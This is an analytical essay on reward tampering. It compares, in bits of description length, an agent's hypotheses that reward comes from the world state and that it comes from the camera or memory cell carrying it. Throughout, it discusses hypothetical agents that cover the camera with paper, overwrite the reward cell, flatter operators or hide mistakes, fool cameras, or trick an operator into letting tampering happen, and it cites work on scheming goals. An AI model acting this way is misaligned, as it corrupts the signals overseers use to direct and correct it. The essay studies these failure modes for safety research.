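| World-state hypothesis | Bits on top of W | Gap | Prior odds, signal to world-state | Starting probability of the signal hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the box | 42 | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
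| Operator's satisfaction, when W has a variable for it | 25 | −15 | 1 to 32,768 | 0.003% |
| Operator's satisfaction, spelled out in full | 5,000 | 4,960 | about 10¹⁴⁹³ to 1 | practically 100% |

The one-step bound applies to the box example. The hypothesis that reward depends on the box in front of the camera takes at most two more bits to specify than the hypothesis that reward depends on what the camera reports. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, the odds favor the camera hypothesis by at most 4 to 1, so the agent would still be quite uncertain between the two.

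The other two rows concern the same fact about the operator, and W determines which one applies because only the shortest program counts. That program is 25 bits long if the agent's W already has a variable for the operator's satisfaction, and 5,000 bits long if it doesn't. The difference of 4,975 bits comes entirely from what W contains, and it is enough to move the agent from near-certainty that the signal hypothesis is false to near-certainty that it is true.

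Forty bits can single out one place in about a trillion, and 25 bits can single out one variable in about 33 million. The satisfaction variable might need fewer bits than the camera because a model that constantly uses the operator's mood to predict what the operator will say and do might well store that variable somewhere easy to reach, and store the camera among thousands of other pieces of equipment. But a model could just as well make the camera easier to reach. If the satisfaction variable took 45 bits, the gap would be 5 bits and the odds would be 32 to 1 in favour of the signal hypothesis.

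Satisfaction also has to be converted into a reward, whereas the score the camera reads already is one. Hutter notes that for smooth models each adjustable number in a theory adds about ½ log₂ n bits, where n is the number of observations. After 10,000 rewards that is 6.6 bits per number. A conversion with two such numbers, a scale and an offset, would lengthen the satisfaction rule from 25 bits to about 38, and its lead over the signal hypothesis would shrink from 15 bits to about 2. However, a W that can predict what the operator will write on the card must already contain the conversion. The rule could then point to the score the operator has in mind before writing it down, and would need no extra bits for the conversion.

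### What does it cost to specify a goal?

Which row an actual agent would fall into depends on how many bits it takes to specify something like human satisfaction. Nobody has measured this for idealised agents, but a related debate about the goals of trained AI systems has produced some estimates. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith asks whether training would favour systems that behave well only to gain power later, because their goals can be simpler. He discusses an analysis by the researcher Evan Hubinger that adds up the complexity of a system's world model, its method of optimising and its goal. The analysis assumes that only the goal differs between systems, which is the same step as cancelling W.

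Carlsmith thinks the remaining differences are tiny. If a system has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a million billion) that could serve as its goal, each can have its own 50-bit address, so an efficient system needs at most 50 bits on average to point to one. He also sees no reason why a complex concept should have a longer address than a simple one. For example, wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may be harder to represent than pleasure, but for a system that has learned both, "go for that" is equally short for either.

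He considers the reply that a system might store its simplest concepts first. Pleasure might then be number 15 in the list and wabi-sabi number 125,355. Those addresses have 4 and 17 binary digits, so even then the difference is only about 13 bits.

Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely on the picture of a list with pointers into it, and his 50 bits are an average, so some concepts could have much longer addresses. He is also writing about goals inside a system, while f and c are hypotheses about where reward comes from. The arithmetic still applies to both the channel and the operator. If W includes concepts for both the camera's reading and the operator's satisfaction, each probably takes a few dozen bits at most to specify, so the gap between them is small and could easily have either sign. The gap could reach thousands of bits only if W lacked one of those concepts.

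For an agent in that position, 5,000 bits may well be too low. That is about 100 words of plain text, which is not much room to define satisfaction in terms of, say, the behaviour of nerve cells. Carlsmith offers an upper estimate for concepts of this kind. If a network with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept gets a million parameters. He considers this estimate conservative, meaning that the true figure is probably lower, but it could still be well above 5,000 bits.

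Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about how many bits a safe goal requires. In their model, a designer has a true reward function over outcomes but can't write it down exactly. The designer sends the agent a message of k bits, such as a compressed record of people's choices between pairs of outcomes, and the agent constructs a substitute reward function from it. They prove that k is at least the mutual information between the two functions, which is the number of bits the substitute carries about the true one. They then argue that, for a sufficiently capable agent that judges only outcomes, a safe substitute would require a "prohibitively large amount of information".

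This supports the bottom row of the table for an agent that has to get its whole goal from the designer. Marklund and colleagues assume that the substitute depends on the true reward function only through the message, so even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can't use that knowledge to fill in what the designer wants. But an agent that has watched people for years, or read what they have written, could get most of those bits from its observations and store them in W. Both hypotheses could then use them without specifying them again, and the rule would only need to point to them. The quantity in their paper is also an average over all the preferences that a designer might have had, whereas K(f|W) is the number of bits needed to specify one particular rule given W.

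Their argument does bear on which variable the rule should point to. They expect a goal that is only roughly right to go badly wrong once a very capable agent pursues it, so a short pointer to a rough variable is not enough. Operator satisfaction is one such variable. If the designers want the agent to do good work, and not merely to please the operator, then satisfaction is one more stage between the work and the reward, and an agent sure of the 25-bit rule would gain by flattering the operator or hiding its mistakes. The rule the designers want points to the quality of the work itself. That rule will be short only if W has an accurate variable for good work as the designers understand it. W may lack one, since an agent can predict its operator's scores fairly well without it.

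### One signal hypothesis for each stage

So far the signal hypothesis has been a single program, but each stage of the channel has its own program. For the camera and the box, the stages include the light at the lens, the image on the camera's sensor, the picture file, the recognised number, the message sent over the network, the voltage on the last cable, the memory cell, and the variable in the agent's program that holds the reward.

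If each of these eight signal hypotheses takes 40 bits, their combined weight is 8 × 2⁻⁴⁰, or 2⁻³⁷, the same as a single 37-bit hypothesis. Combining them raises their odds relative to the number-on-the-box hypothesis from 4:1 to 32:1. Their odds relative to the 25-bit satisfaction rule rise from 1:32,768 to 1:4,096, and the change relative to the 5,000-bit version is too small to notice.

Eight hypotheses can gain at most three bits in this way if none is shorter than 40 bits. If the hypothesis for each stage were two bits longer than the one before, the whole family would gain only 0.4 bits over its shortest member. Even a thousand equally long signal hypotheses would gain only ten bits. World-state hypotheses also come in families. Reward might equal the number on the box's display, the number in the circuit that drives the display, or some earlier quantity from which the box calculates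 that number. If there were four of these at 42 bits each, they would offset two of the three bits.

Which hypotheses predict a gain also depends on the kind of tampering. If the eight signal hypotheses are 40 bits each and the box display is 42, an agent with these weights starts out 97% confident that the sheet of paper would raise its reward, because all eight signal hypotheses predict it. If the agent instead considers overwriting the memory cell, only the hypotheses about the cell and about the variable after it predict a gain. The other six, like the box display, predict no gain, so the agent is about 24% confident that overwriting the cell would work.

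## When is the world-state hypothesis the shorter one?

So far, both hypotheses have used the same world model W, so its length cancelled. Cohen's chess example drops that assumption. He imagines an agent that has only ever observed chess boards and played chess, and compares two complete accounts of its situation. Under the world-state hypothesis, the world is a chess board and reward comes from winning. Under the signal hypothesis, the world is Earth, a computer there simulates chess games, and reward comes from the memory cell where that computer records whether the game has been won. The world-state hypothesis is shorter here because it only has to describe the rules of chess, while the signal hypothesis also has to describe Earth, the computer and the memory cell.

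Suppose the rules of chess take roughly 4,000 bits and "reward comes from winning" takes another 20. At the low end of Hutter's guess, a program for known physics takes about 16,000 bits, and coordinates for the computer take about 350 more. The signal hypothesis is then roughly 16,330 bits longer than the world-state hypothesis. Both account for every game the agent has played, so its record doesn't offset the signal hypothesis's extra length.

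In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen concludes that an agent in this position would assume the world-state hypothesis is true and spend no time testing it. A test would also be hard to devise, because the agent can act only by moving pieces and would have to send a message to the people watching through its pawn moves.

A chess-playing agent could suspect that reward has a source besides winning without describing the world outside the game. For example, it could consider the hypothesis "reward comes from winning, or from playing these four moves in a row". With about 30 legal moves at each turn, naming the sequence takes about 20 bits. But there are some 800,000 such sequences, and the rules of chess give the agent no reason to expect a reward from any of them. It would give each one about a one in a million chance of working and keep trying to win. To identify a sequence that might crash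 the program, it would need a model of the program.

### What the observations force into the model

The chess case is an instance of a general condition. Let W now be the shortest model that predicts the agent's observations well, and let E be whatever has to be added to W before it contains a reward channel. The gap becomes:

gap = K(f|W) − K(c|W,E) − K(E|W)

The last term is new, and it is needed because the signal hypothesis has to include every part of the channel's surroundings that the agent's observations do not already force into W. In the chess example, this term is 16,000 bits.

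Something belongs in W when including it saves more bits in predicting the observations than it takes to state. Suppose the chess agent plays against a person, and a model of Earth with that person on it saves half a bit per move in predicting their play, compared with a model of chess alone. After 32,000 of their moves, or about 800 games, the model of Earth has saved as many bits as it takes to state. But a hundred-bit addition, such as "this opponent blunders more often late in the game", might save most of the same bits, and then Earth stays out of W. Rewards give no extra reason to include Earth, since both hypotheses predict them equally well.

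The world-state hypothesis can also be the longer one. In an example from *identify causal goals*, a teacher shows an AI strawberries through a webcam, and the AI receives only pixels. The teacher wants it to learn that something causing the pixels is a strawberry, but it might learn that the pixel pattern itself is one. If the AI predicts pixels directly from earlier pixels, without representing objects, then W contains the picture but no strawberry. A hypothesis about the physical fruit has to add the strawberry, which makes it longer than the signal hypothesis. In chess, the signal hypothesis was longer because it had to add something missing from W.

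### A robot in one room

Suppose a robot puts cups on a shelf. A camera on the ceiling photographs the shelf, a computer in the next room counts the cups in the picture, and the robot receives the count as its reward. The robot also has its own camera, and to predict what that camera will show, it has to model the shelf, the cups and the way one object hides another. A hypothesis about the ceiling camera adds little to W, because that camera is another object in the room and much the same optics determine what it records. A hypothesis about the memory cell in the computer adds a great deal, because nothing the robot observes, apart from its reward, depends on how that computer works.

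Cohen and colleagues tried to exploit a difference of this kind in BoMAI, their agent in a sealed room. BoMAI cares only about reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. They worried that it might trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that would alter the memory cell holding its reward. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the hypothesis that reward is what the operator gives fits as well as the hypothesis that reward is what the computer has stored.

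Their remedy is a prior that penalises a model for the memory it uses during an episode. It relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is roughly that a sufficiently accurate model that makes reward depend on the agent's effects outside the room needs more memory than the true model, because it has to track the outside world as well as the room. They prove that, under this assumption, BoMAI eventually settles on models that give it no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability that approaches one as the penalty increases.

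They offer some preliminary evidence from ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the above-median entries on a public leaderboard. The width of its largest layer was 20 for a task whose state is 2 numbers, and 1,600 for a task with 24. But the width was only 400 for another task with 24 numbers, so the size of the environment is not the only factor. They point out a better test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it.

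A program that generates the whole universe from physical laws already includes the computer next door. Simulating that computer takes more memory but doesn't make the program longer, so only a penalty on memory counts against it. For an agent with a simplicity prior, E is therefore large when W is a special-purpose model, such as the rules of chess, and may be close to zero when W is built from general laws.

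### An agent that works with computers

When an agent maintains a company's computers and security cameras, its observations depend on what those devices do, so W has to describe them and E is close to zero. The gap then depends only on the two pointers, as in the earlier count.

The table compares the cases. Apart from the rough guesses about physics and coordinates, the figures are invented.

| Agent | Where the signal hypothesis reads reward | World-state rule (bits) | Extra world E (bits) | Pointer to the channel (bits) | Gap |
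|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess player | Memory cell | 20 | 16,000 | 350 | −16,330 |
| Robot with cups | Memory cell next door | 30 | 5,000 | 40 | −5,010 |
| Robot with cups | Ceiling camera | 30 | 100 | 40 | −110 |
| Maintainer of computers | Camera or memory cell | 25 to 5,000 | 0 | 40 | −15 to 4,960 |

Even the ceiling camera adds too many bits for the robot to consider the signal hypothesis if it ignores hypotheses more than 30 bits behind, the threshold used earlier for Cohen's Assumption 3. A hundred bits is a short piece of code, so a world model has to be quite detailed before the signal hypothesis becomes a serious candidate.

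Cohen expects most advanced agents to have models that detailed, because most economically useful work takes place in the real world. He considers exceptions such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices. Both work on small artificial problems whose solutions are useful elsewhere, but people had to notice that those problems were worth solving. A very advanced agent could find such problems better than people can, so an operator with a real-world goal would have little incentive to confine it to one of them.

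This argument is about usefulness, but an operator might instead confine an agent for safety. BoMAI is Cohen's own example of such a design, though he doesn't expect many developers to confine their agents this way unless regulation requires it or they specifically want to prevent tampering.

His other reason is that agents are expected to use pre-trained world models, which would change the count even for chess. Suppose a chess agent starts with a model that describes both chess and computers, and can state its hypotheses in terms of that model. It might need 30 bits to pick out chess and the rule about winning, and 50 bits to pick out a memory cell in a computer that runs the game. The world-state hypothesis would then be shorter by 20 bits instead of 16,330, even though the agent has played no extra games. A 20-bit lead means odds of about a million to one, which are long but within the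 30-bit threshold. The chess exception therefore applies mainly to agents that start without a pre-trained model.

Which hypothesis is shorter can also change as a single agent learns. The strawberry article on Arbital points out that a concept referring to the psychology of the person who labels the examples can compete with the concept of a strawberry only once the AI understands that psychology. An AI might understand only strawberries while its designers are testing it and learn about the labeller later. The tests would then have measured the gap in simplicity between the two concepts when it most favoured the designers.

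### Does a rich model have a short name for the intended rule?

A detailed world model shortens the signal hypothesis, but it can also shorten the intended rule. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to get information out of a trained model, considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is going on. The report's premise is that the model may represent the tampering even when it's invisible on camera. It might have to, just as a model has to keep track of the number on the magic box while the sheet of paper hides it, in order to predict what the camera will see after someone takes the paper away.

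So the number is probably somewhere in W, and the intended rule is short if W stores it as a separate variable. But W can contain a fact in a form that is hard to read. The report treats extracting such facts from a model as an open problem, and its proposed solutions have run into a relevant difficulty.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a "reporter", a program that answers people's questions by examining the predictive model's internal state. The reporter might translate that state directly into an answer about what happened, or it might simulate a person looking at the camera footage and give the answer that person would believe. The simulation needs a description of how people draw conclusions, but the organisation takes seriously cases in which simulation is still much simpler and faster than direct translation. In such a case, K(f|W) is large even though W contains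 everything the intended rule refers to. A rule about what people will believe after seeing the footage would be shorter, and an agent sure of that rule would gain by fooling the camera.

Making W richer therefore removes a large handicap from the signal hypothesis without necessarily putting it ahead.

### A parallel dispute about preferences

People have more closely examined an argument with a similar structure, about inferring a person's values from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and looks for the shortest combination of a reward function and a planner that explains this behaviour.

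Take someone who sets an alarm for a morning run and then switches it off. A reasonable explanation is that this person wants to run but plans badly when sleepy. Three degenerate explanations predict the same behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces exactly this behaviour whatever the reward function is.
- The person wants to do each thing they actually do, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
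- The person wants to avoid each thing they actually do, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The three degenerate explanations are all close to the shortest possible length, at least in a programming language that can express the following two steps briefly. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour, so describing the behaviour takes at most a few bits more than the shortest explanation. Each degenerate explanation can then be built from the behaviour with a few more bits.

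The conjecture that the reasonable explanation is much longer rests on how much that explanation has to specify, including the strength of each of the person's biases. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people are willing to pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Choosing one reasonable explanation therefore involves many decisions that the behaviour doesn't settle.

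The main reply is that the reasonable explanation might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The shortest program that produces all of a person's actions might work by applying their real planner to their real values. Each degenerate explanation would then contain the reasonable one, plus a few bits. The proof allows for this, because it shows only that the degenerate explanations are close to the shortest possible. The complexity of human values and biases doesn't defeat this reply, since the behaviour they produce is complicated too. Similar reasoning would also count against physics, where one could replace the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe with an empty initial state and a single "law" that lists every event. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

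The reasonable explanation determines how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, whereas in each degenerate explanation the shortfall is the same everywhere. If no short program can compute those shortfalls from the behaviour, the reasonable explanation must be longer than the degenerate ones. One NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper objected that the draft simply assumed this extra content was complex even given the behaviour, but later found the explanation for the assumption convincing.

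But the answer depends on that assumption. If the reasonable explanation is the shortest generator, anyone who found the shortest generator could use it to identify the shortfalls. The dispute therefore depends on what the shortest program for human behaviour looks like, which nobody knows. A brain may well not divide neatly into values and a planner, which is some reason to accept Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, though not their argument for it.

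### What carries over to reward

Almost the same reply applies, because the gap depends on how long the intended rule is given W, not on how complicated human values are when stated without W.

Armstrong and Mindermann's point about disputed judgements also applies here. If the intended rule is about the score the operator should have given, it has to specify which scores are mistakes, and W may not contain that information. Specifying typing errors may take only a few bits, but specifying whether a score is a mistake when the operator enjoyed the agent's flattery could take many more.

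The degenerate explanations still have no close counterpart here, and the chess case adds a reason why. Every explanation of a person's behaviour has to generate that behaviour, so a planner can copy it with almost no added complexity. But a model that predicts an agent's observations doesn't have to contain the reward channel.

The NeurIPS reviewer instead compared the planner to a function that corrupts reward. A planner can distort a person's values on the way to their behaviour, much as a channel can distort a fact on the way to the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward to show that, without assumptions about the distortion, some possible reward function makes the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss, whatever the agent does. An agent meant to pursue the fact therefore needs some information about the channel.

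Experiments on preferences suggest that such information can help. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) compared methods that learn how a demonstrator plans with methods that assume a particular way of planning. An optimal planner obtained more reward with the reward functions inferred by either learning method than with those inferred under the fixed assumptions. In one setting the learner also knew the true rewards for some of the tasks, and a preference for short explanations can't supply that information. Designers could similarly give an agent labelled examples of tampering, although the labels would have to reach it through a separate channel, like the button in Cohen's interview.

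The two problems differ most in whether evidence can distinguish the rival hypotheses. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls rival accounts of a person's preferences "prediction-identical", meaning no observation will favour one over the other. The signal and world-state hypotheses make identical predictions only until something makes the reading differ from the fact.

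## Can the agent's data decide between the two?

So far the comparison has mostly covered the lengths of the two hypotheses, but the agent also has a record of past rewards. The minimum description length principle, a method for choosing between explanations of data, puts both considerations on one scale. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts with its simplest version, the two-part code, which picks the hypothesis H with the smallest sum

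L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the description length of the hypothesis. L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), which Hutter adds to a theory's length to account for the data D that the theory fails to predict. It is, in effect, the number of bits needed to list the hypothesis's errors.

Subtracting one sum from the other gives the signal hypothesis's lead:

lead = gap + L(D|world-state hypothesis) − L(D|signal hypothesis)

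Each bit of lead doubles the odds, so this is Bayes' rule again, written in bits.

### A channel that nobody has disturbed

As long as the reading has always matched the fact, the last two terms are equal, so the lead equals the gap. This holds even if both hypotheses predict rewards poorly. Suppose the world model W gives a 30% chance that the box will display 0.61 tomorrow and a negligible chance that anything will block the camera. Both hypotheses then give a 30% chance to a reward of 0.61, and recording that reward takes 1.7 bits under each. An erratic box lengthens the record by the same amount under both. The earlier count gave a two-bit gap, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 however long the record is.

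Even tampering doesn't change the odds if it happens to produce the right number. If a sheet of paper marked "0.58" is in front of a box that displays 0.58, the agent can't learn which of the two numbers determined its reward.

### Which errors count

Real channels produce errors. Taken literally, the hypothesis "reward equals the number on the box" gives zero probability to any other reward, so a single error would rule it out. A usable version has to allow for some errors, and so does a usable signal hypothesis.

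Suppose that 20 of 10,000 rewards arrive as 0.00 although the box displays something else. A hypothesis that treats these as random faults, at a rate of 1 in 500, needs about 9 bits for each faulty reward and a tiny fraction of a bit for each correct one:

10,000 × (−0.002 log₂ 0.002 − 0.998 log₂ 0.998) ≈ 208 bits

This only records which rewards were faulty. If their values had varied over the whole scale, recording the values would take another 133 bits.

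The effect on the odds depends on whether W can predict the faults. If they come from electrical interference in the last cable, and nothing the agent observes gives any warning, both hypotheses miss all 20 and need the 208 bits, so the lead doesn't change.

Suppose a cleaner's cloth sometimes hangs over the lens, and the character-recognition software outputs 0.00 when it finds no number. The agent's own second camera shows the cloth, so W can predict that the first camera's view will be blocked, and the signal hypothesis predicts all 20 rewards correctly. The world-state hypothesis still gets them wrong and falls 208 bits further behind, which multiplies the odds against it by about 4 × 10⁶².

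In an intermediate case, the agent can't see the cloth but knows that the cleaner came on 100 occasions, and the cloth covered the lens on 20 of them. The signal hypothesis then needs about 72 bits to record which 20, and its advantage shrinks to 136 bits.

Faults inside the camera are a less obvious case. If the agent receives only the reward, an unforeseeable fault there adds the same number of bits under both hypotheses. If the agent also receives the camera's picture, it has to encode the fault as part of the picture under either hypothesis. The signal hypothesis then gets the reward right without extra bits, while the world-state hypothesis needs more bits to account for an error that was visible in the picture.

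### Exception clauses

If all 20 errors have one cause, the world-state hypothesis can save bits by adding a clause instead of recording each error separately: reward equals the number on the box, except when a cloth covers the lens, when it equals 0.00. If W already has a variable for whether something covers the lens, the clause might take 40 bits (an invented figure), including about 7 to specify the value 0.00. Adding it would then save bits once there were four such errors in 10,000 rewards, since recording four as noise takes 51 bits and recording three takes only 39.

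| Cause of the 20 errors | Extra bits, signal hypothesis | Extra bits, world-state hypothesis | Change in the signal hypothesis's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable interference | 208 | 208 | 0 |
| Cloth, on 20 of 100 known visits | 72 | 208 | 136 |
| Cloth the agent can see | 0 | 208 | 208 |
| Cloth the agent can see, with a clause | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The clause reduces the signal hypothesis's lead from 210 bits to 42. The odds in its favor are still about four trillion to one, but the lead no longer grows each time the cloth covers the lens.

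The clause also affects what the agent expects from tampering. Under this clause, covering the lens brings a reward of 0.00, whatever is written on the paper, so an agent that trusted it would leave the lens alone. Another possible clause is "except when something covers the lens, when reward equals whatever the camera sees". It fits the 20 errors equally well, but it predicts that the paper marked "1.00" will bring a reward of 1.00. With that clause, the world-state hypothesis predicts the same rewards as the signal hypothesis whether or not something covers the lens, but it takes more bits to specify.

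Signal hypotheses can need exceptions too. If a designer notices the cloth each time and types in the number on the box by hand, the reward matches the box, and the hypothesis about the camera needs an exception. A hypothesis about the memory cell doesn't, because the typed number is stored there too.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen discusses a button that marks a reward as invalid without replacing it. He points out that the agent sees no reward while somebody is pressing the button, so a hypothesis can predict any number for those moments. Strictly speaking, "reward equals what the camera sees" then needs no extra clause about the button. It would need one only if pressing the button meant that the camera's number was definitely wrong, and then "reward is zero while somebody is pressing the button" would be enough.

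One clause covers every press, so the signal hypothesis is no longer after a thousand demonstrations with sheets of paper than after one. To make it too long for the agent to consider, as Cohen suggests, the designers would have to invalidate rewards by a rule that takes hundreds of bits to state and that W does not already contain.

### Why experiments favour one side

An agent that covers the lens itself can produce as many discrepancies as it likes, though it may not choose to. Suppose it holds up sheets of paper with numbers picked at random. A world-state hypothesis that allows for one error in 500, with all wrong values equally likely, needs about 15.6 bits to record each resulting reward, so two sheets cancel a 30-bit head start. The clause about the cloth doesn't help, because it predicts 0.00 and the agent receives the number on the paper.

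To refute a signal hypothesis in the same way, the agent would have to receive a reward that differs from the reading at the point the hypothesis specifies. This could happen if that point is the camera, since the agent could feed its own voltages into the wire, but not if it is the memory cell from which the agent's program copies its reward. If the agent predicts the cell's contents incorrectly, W is wrong about what goes into the cell, but the rule that reward equals those contents isn't refuted.

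So at least one signal hypothesis fits the results of every experiment, while every world-state hypothesis would be contradicted by some act of tampering. This is one way to understand the 2022 abstract's claim that no observation can refute this kind of signal hypothesis.

### When a reading is only evidence

The refutation by paper assumes that every number the agent receives is a true reward. This is correct by definition for AIXI, because AIXI maximises the sum of those numbers. But designers could try to build an agent whose goal is to maximise a true reward it never observes directly, and which treats each number it receives as evidence about that reward.

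Some of Cohen's remarks seem to describe such an agent. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that the agent would wonder which hypothesis constitutes reward, "rather than being a priori sure" that its past rewards are the physical signals. In the interview, he describes reward as an observation that the algorithm takes as evidence about its goal, but he also says that the sheet of paper falsifies the world-state hypothesis. It can do so only if the number on the paper counts as a reward. These remarks are consistent if the agent is unsure what causes its rewards but never doubts that the numbers it received were rewards.

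An agent that did doubt this would learn nothing from the paper. One of its hypotheses is that the number the camera sees matters. The other is that the number on the box matters and the camera normally reports it. Once the paper is up, W predicts a reading of 1.00 under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 when that reading arrives.

The difference in description length therefore matters much more for an agent that treats readings only as evidence, since it may decide the question permanently. For an agent like AIXI, evidence from a few sheets of paper can outweigh the difference. Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that the agent can never tell the message from its referent, which fits an agent that treats readings only as evidence better than one like AIXI.

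*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) shows that such an agent has no direct incentive to corrupt its data if one set of beliefs covers both the world and the true reward. A Bayesian agent can't plan to move its own beliefs in a chosen direction. If it puts up the paper itself, it knows beforehand that the reading will be 1.00, so the reading gives it no reason to think the box displays a higher number. But it may still prefer a situation where the data are corrupt. An agent that is 80% confident that the camera's number is what matters would want the paper in place for its own sake. When the data consist only of a reward signal, Everitt and Hutter call high reward through corruption and high true utility "empirically indistinguishable".

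The designers also have to specify how the readings relate to the true reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that the agent can't learn this relation from data, because it never observes the true reward to compare with the readings. One proposal derives the relation from the assumption that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of the task, but this gives the wrong answer for data the agent has tampered with, because those data don't come from users' rational choices.

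Designers could instead compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. In an example from the 2019 paper, an agent has to bring diamonds to a goal area and can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to its camera lens. Rewarding the agent for the diamonds it believes are there, rather than the ones it sees, removes the incentive to add fakes as long as its beliefs track the real diamonds. The agent has reason to keep its beliefs accurate, because it can clear its view again and needs to predict what it will then see.

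The remedy requires that the reward function interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and that observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. Cohen objects in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that the remedy works only in a known environment, for which designers would have to write a perfect world model by hand. The 2019 paper does allow for learned models, and says their beliefs are interpretable at least in principle. In practice, reading facts out of a learned model is an unsolved problem.

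### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study how much an agent can learn about true reward from unreliable readings. In their model, every state has a true reward, which a corruption function turns into the reward the agent observes. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

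Their no-free-lunch theorem, which Armstrong and Mindermann borrowed for preferences, assumes that possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and that the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Under these conditions, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which each true reward is one minus its value in the first world. The paper's example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.7 when it bakes a cake (these figures are invented). In one world, the cake's reading is correct and the shower's true reward is 0. In the mirror world, the shower's true reward is 1 and the cake's is 0.3, so the cake's reading is the corrupt one.

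Both worlds produce the same readings. A robot has a regret of 0.7 per step if it always showers in the first world or always bakes in the second. If it splits its time equally between the two activities, its regret is 0.35 per step in either world, and no policy can guarantee less.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so an agent can still consider one world more probable than the other. But the descriptions of the two worlds differ in length by only a few bits, as do descriptions of a person's values and of their exact opposite. A simplicity prior can therefore favour either world only slightly, and no data will change the odds between them.

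The conditions are very broad, and if rewards can be corrupted in any way, readings have no particular connection to true reward. The 2017 paper therefore also considers a much easier problem, in which designers guarantee that some states are free of corruption and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. In this problem, the agent also can't get trapped, it can stay in any state it likes, and high true rewards are common.

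Even then, whenever q is at least 2, some sets of environments lead to nearly the worst possible regret, which approaches 0.9 per step with ten risky states. This holds both for an agent that maximises observed reward and, under almost any prior, for one that maximises expected true reward. After exploring, the second agent settles in the state whose reading best indicates high true reward, and in the bad case that reading is wrong. The agent never finds out, because it can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state.

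### Readings from somewhere else

The 2017 paper also shows how better data can help. With what it calls decoupled feedback, an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which corrupts the readings received there. If the agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, this must be true, since otherwise both states would be corrupt. An ordinary agent receives a reading of each state's reward only in that state, so if it observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, it can rule out only that both readings are wrong.

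More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward function in finite expected time if it can get from any state to any other and can observe each state's reward either from a state guaranteed to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, a majority vote among the observations gives the true reward.

For the magic box, this would mean checking the number from several places, at most a few of which the agent could have compromised. A sheet of paper in front of one camera would then look like corruption at that camera. The guarantee depends on the limit q, which the designers have to supply. Without that limit, according to the 2017 paper, the agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

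Cohen objects that richer feedback can be consistently corrupted in this way. He considers an agent whose designers tell it how good the world would be after various hypothetical sequences of actions and observations. Some sequences would secretly launch other powerful programs while the agent's observations looked normal. A human labeller who saw only the actions and observations couldn't be expected to give such a sequence the very low score it deserves. The agent would therefore learn that a situation is as good as a labeller with this limited view would think it is. Comparing labels wouldn't expose the error, because every labeller with the same view would make it. Cohen and colleagues also describe a similar failure in approximate solutions to assistance games, where an agent learns its goal from a person's choices instead of from a reward signal.

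The two positions are compatible. Decoupled feedback can expose a covered lens or a faulty sensor, cases where some readings are still right. But it can't distinguish "reward is how good the world is" from "reward is what labellers report" if the labellers are wrong in the same way every time.

### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

Vanessa Kosoy, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, asks when an agent can learn to pursue a reward that it doesn't perceive. Sometimes it can't, even if it knows exactly how its actions change the world and none of them are irreversible. In Kosoy's first example, two hypotheses assign different rewards to two states and recommend different actions. The agent can never find out which hypothesis to follow, because no experiment gives it any information about the reward it got. Kosoy compares this to caring about an invisible being whose existence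 has no observable effects.

Kosoy's solution is to define reward in terms of observable consequences. Kosoy represents a state by the probabilities of everything the agent might observe after each course of action, so two states with the same observable future count as one. The reward must then be a continuous function of the state, and the reward of a random mixture of states must be the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for every such function, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of what the reward was when the experiment began. Kosoy also proves a limit on the agent's regret, provided that the experiments take a limited time on average and some further assumptions hold, including the absence of traps.

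For example, a robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It sees every ball perfectly but doesn't perceive its reward until it weighs one. The number on the magic box is similar, since an agent can take the paper away and look.

But the reward function of Kosoy's robot is fixed in advance. The robot already knows that weight is what counts and only has to learn facts about the world. An agent that is unsure whether the box or the camera matters can find out both numbers, but if it treats readings only as evidence, it can't learn from any experiment which number is its reward, as in Kosoy's first example.

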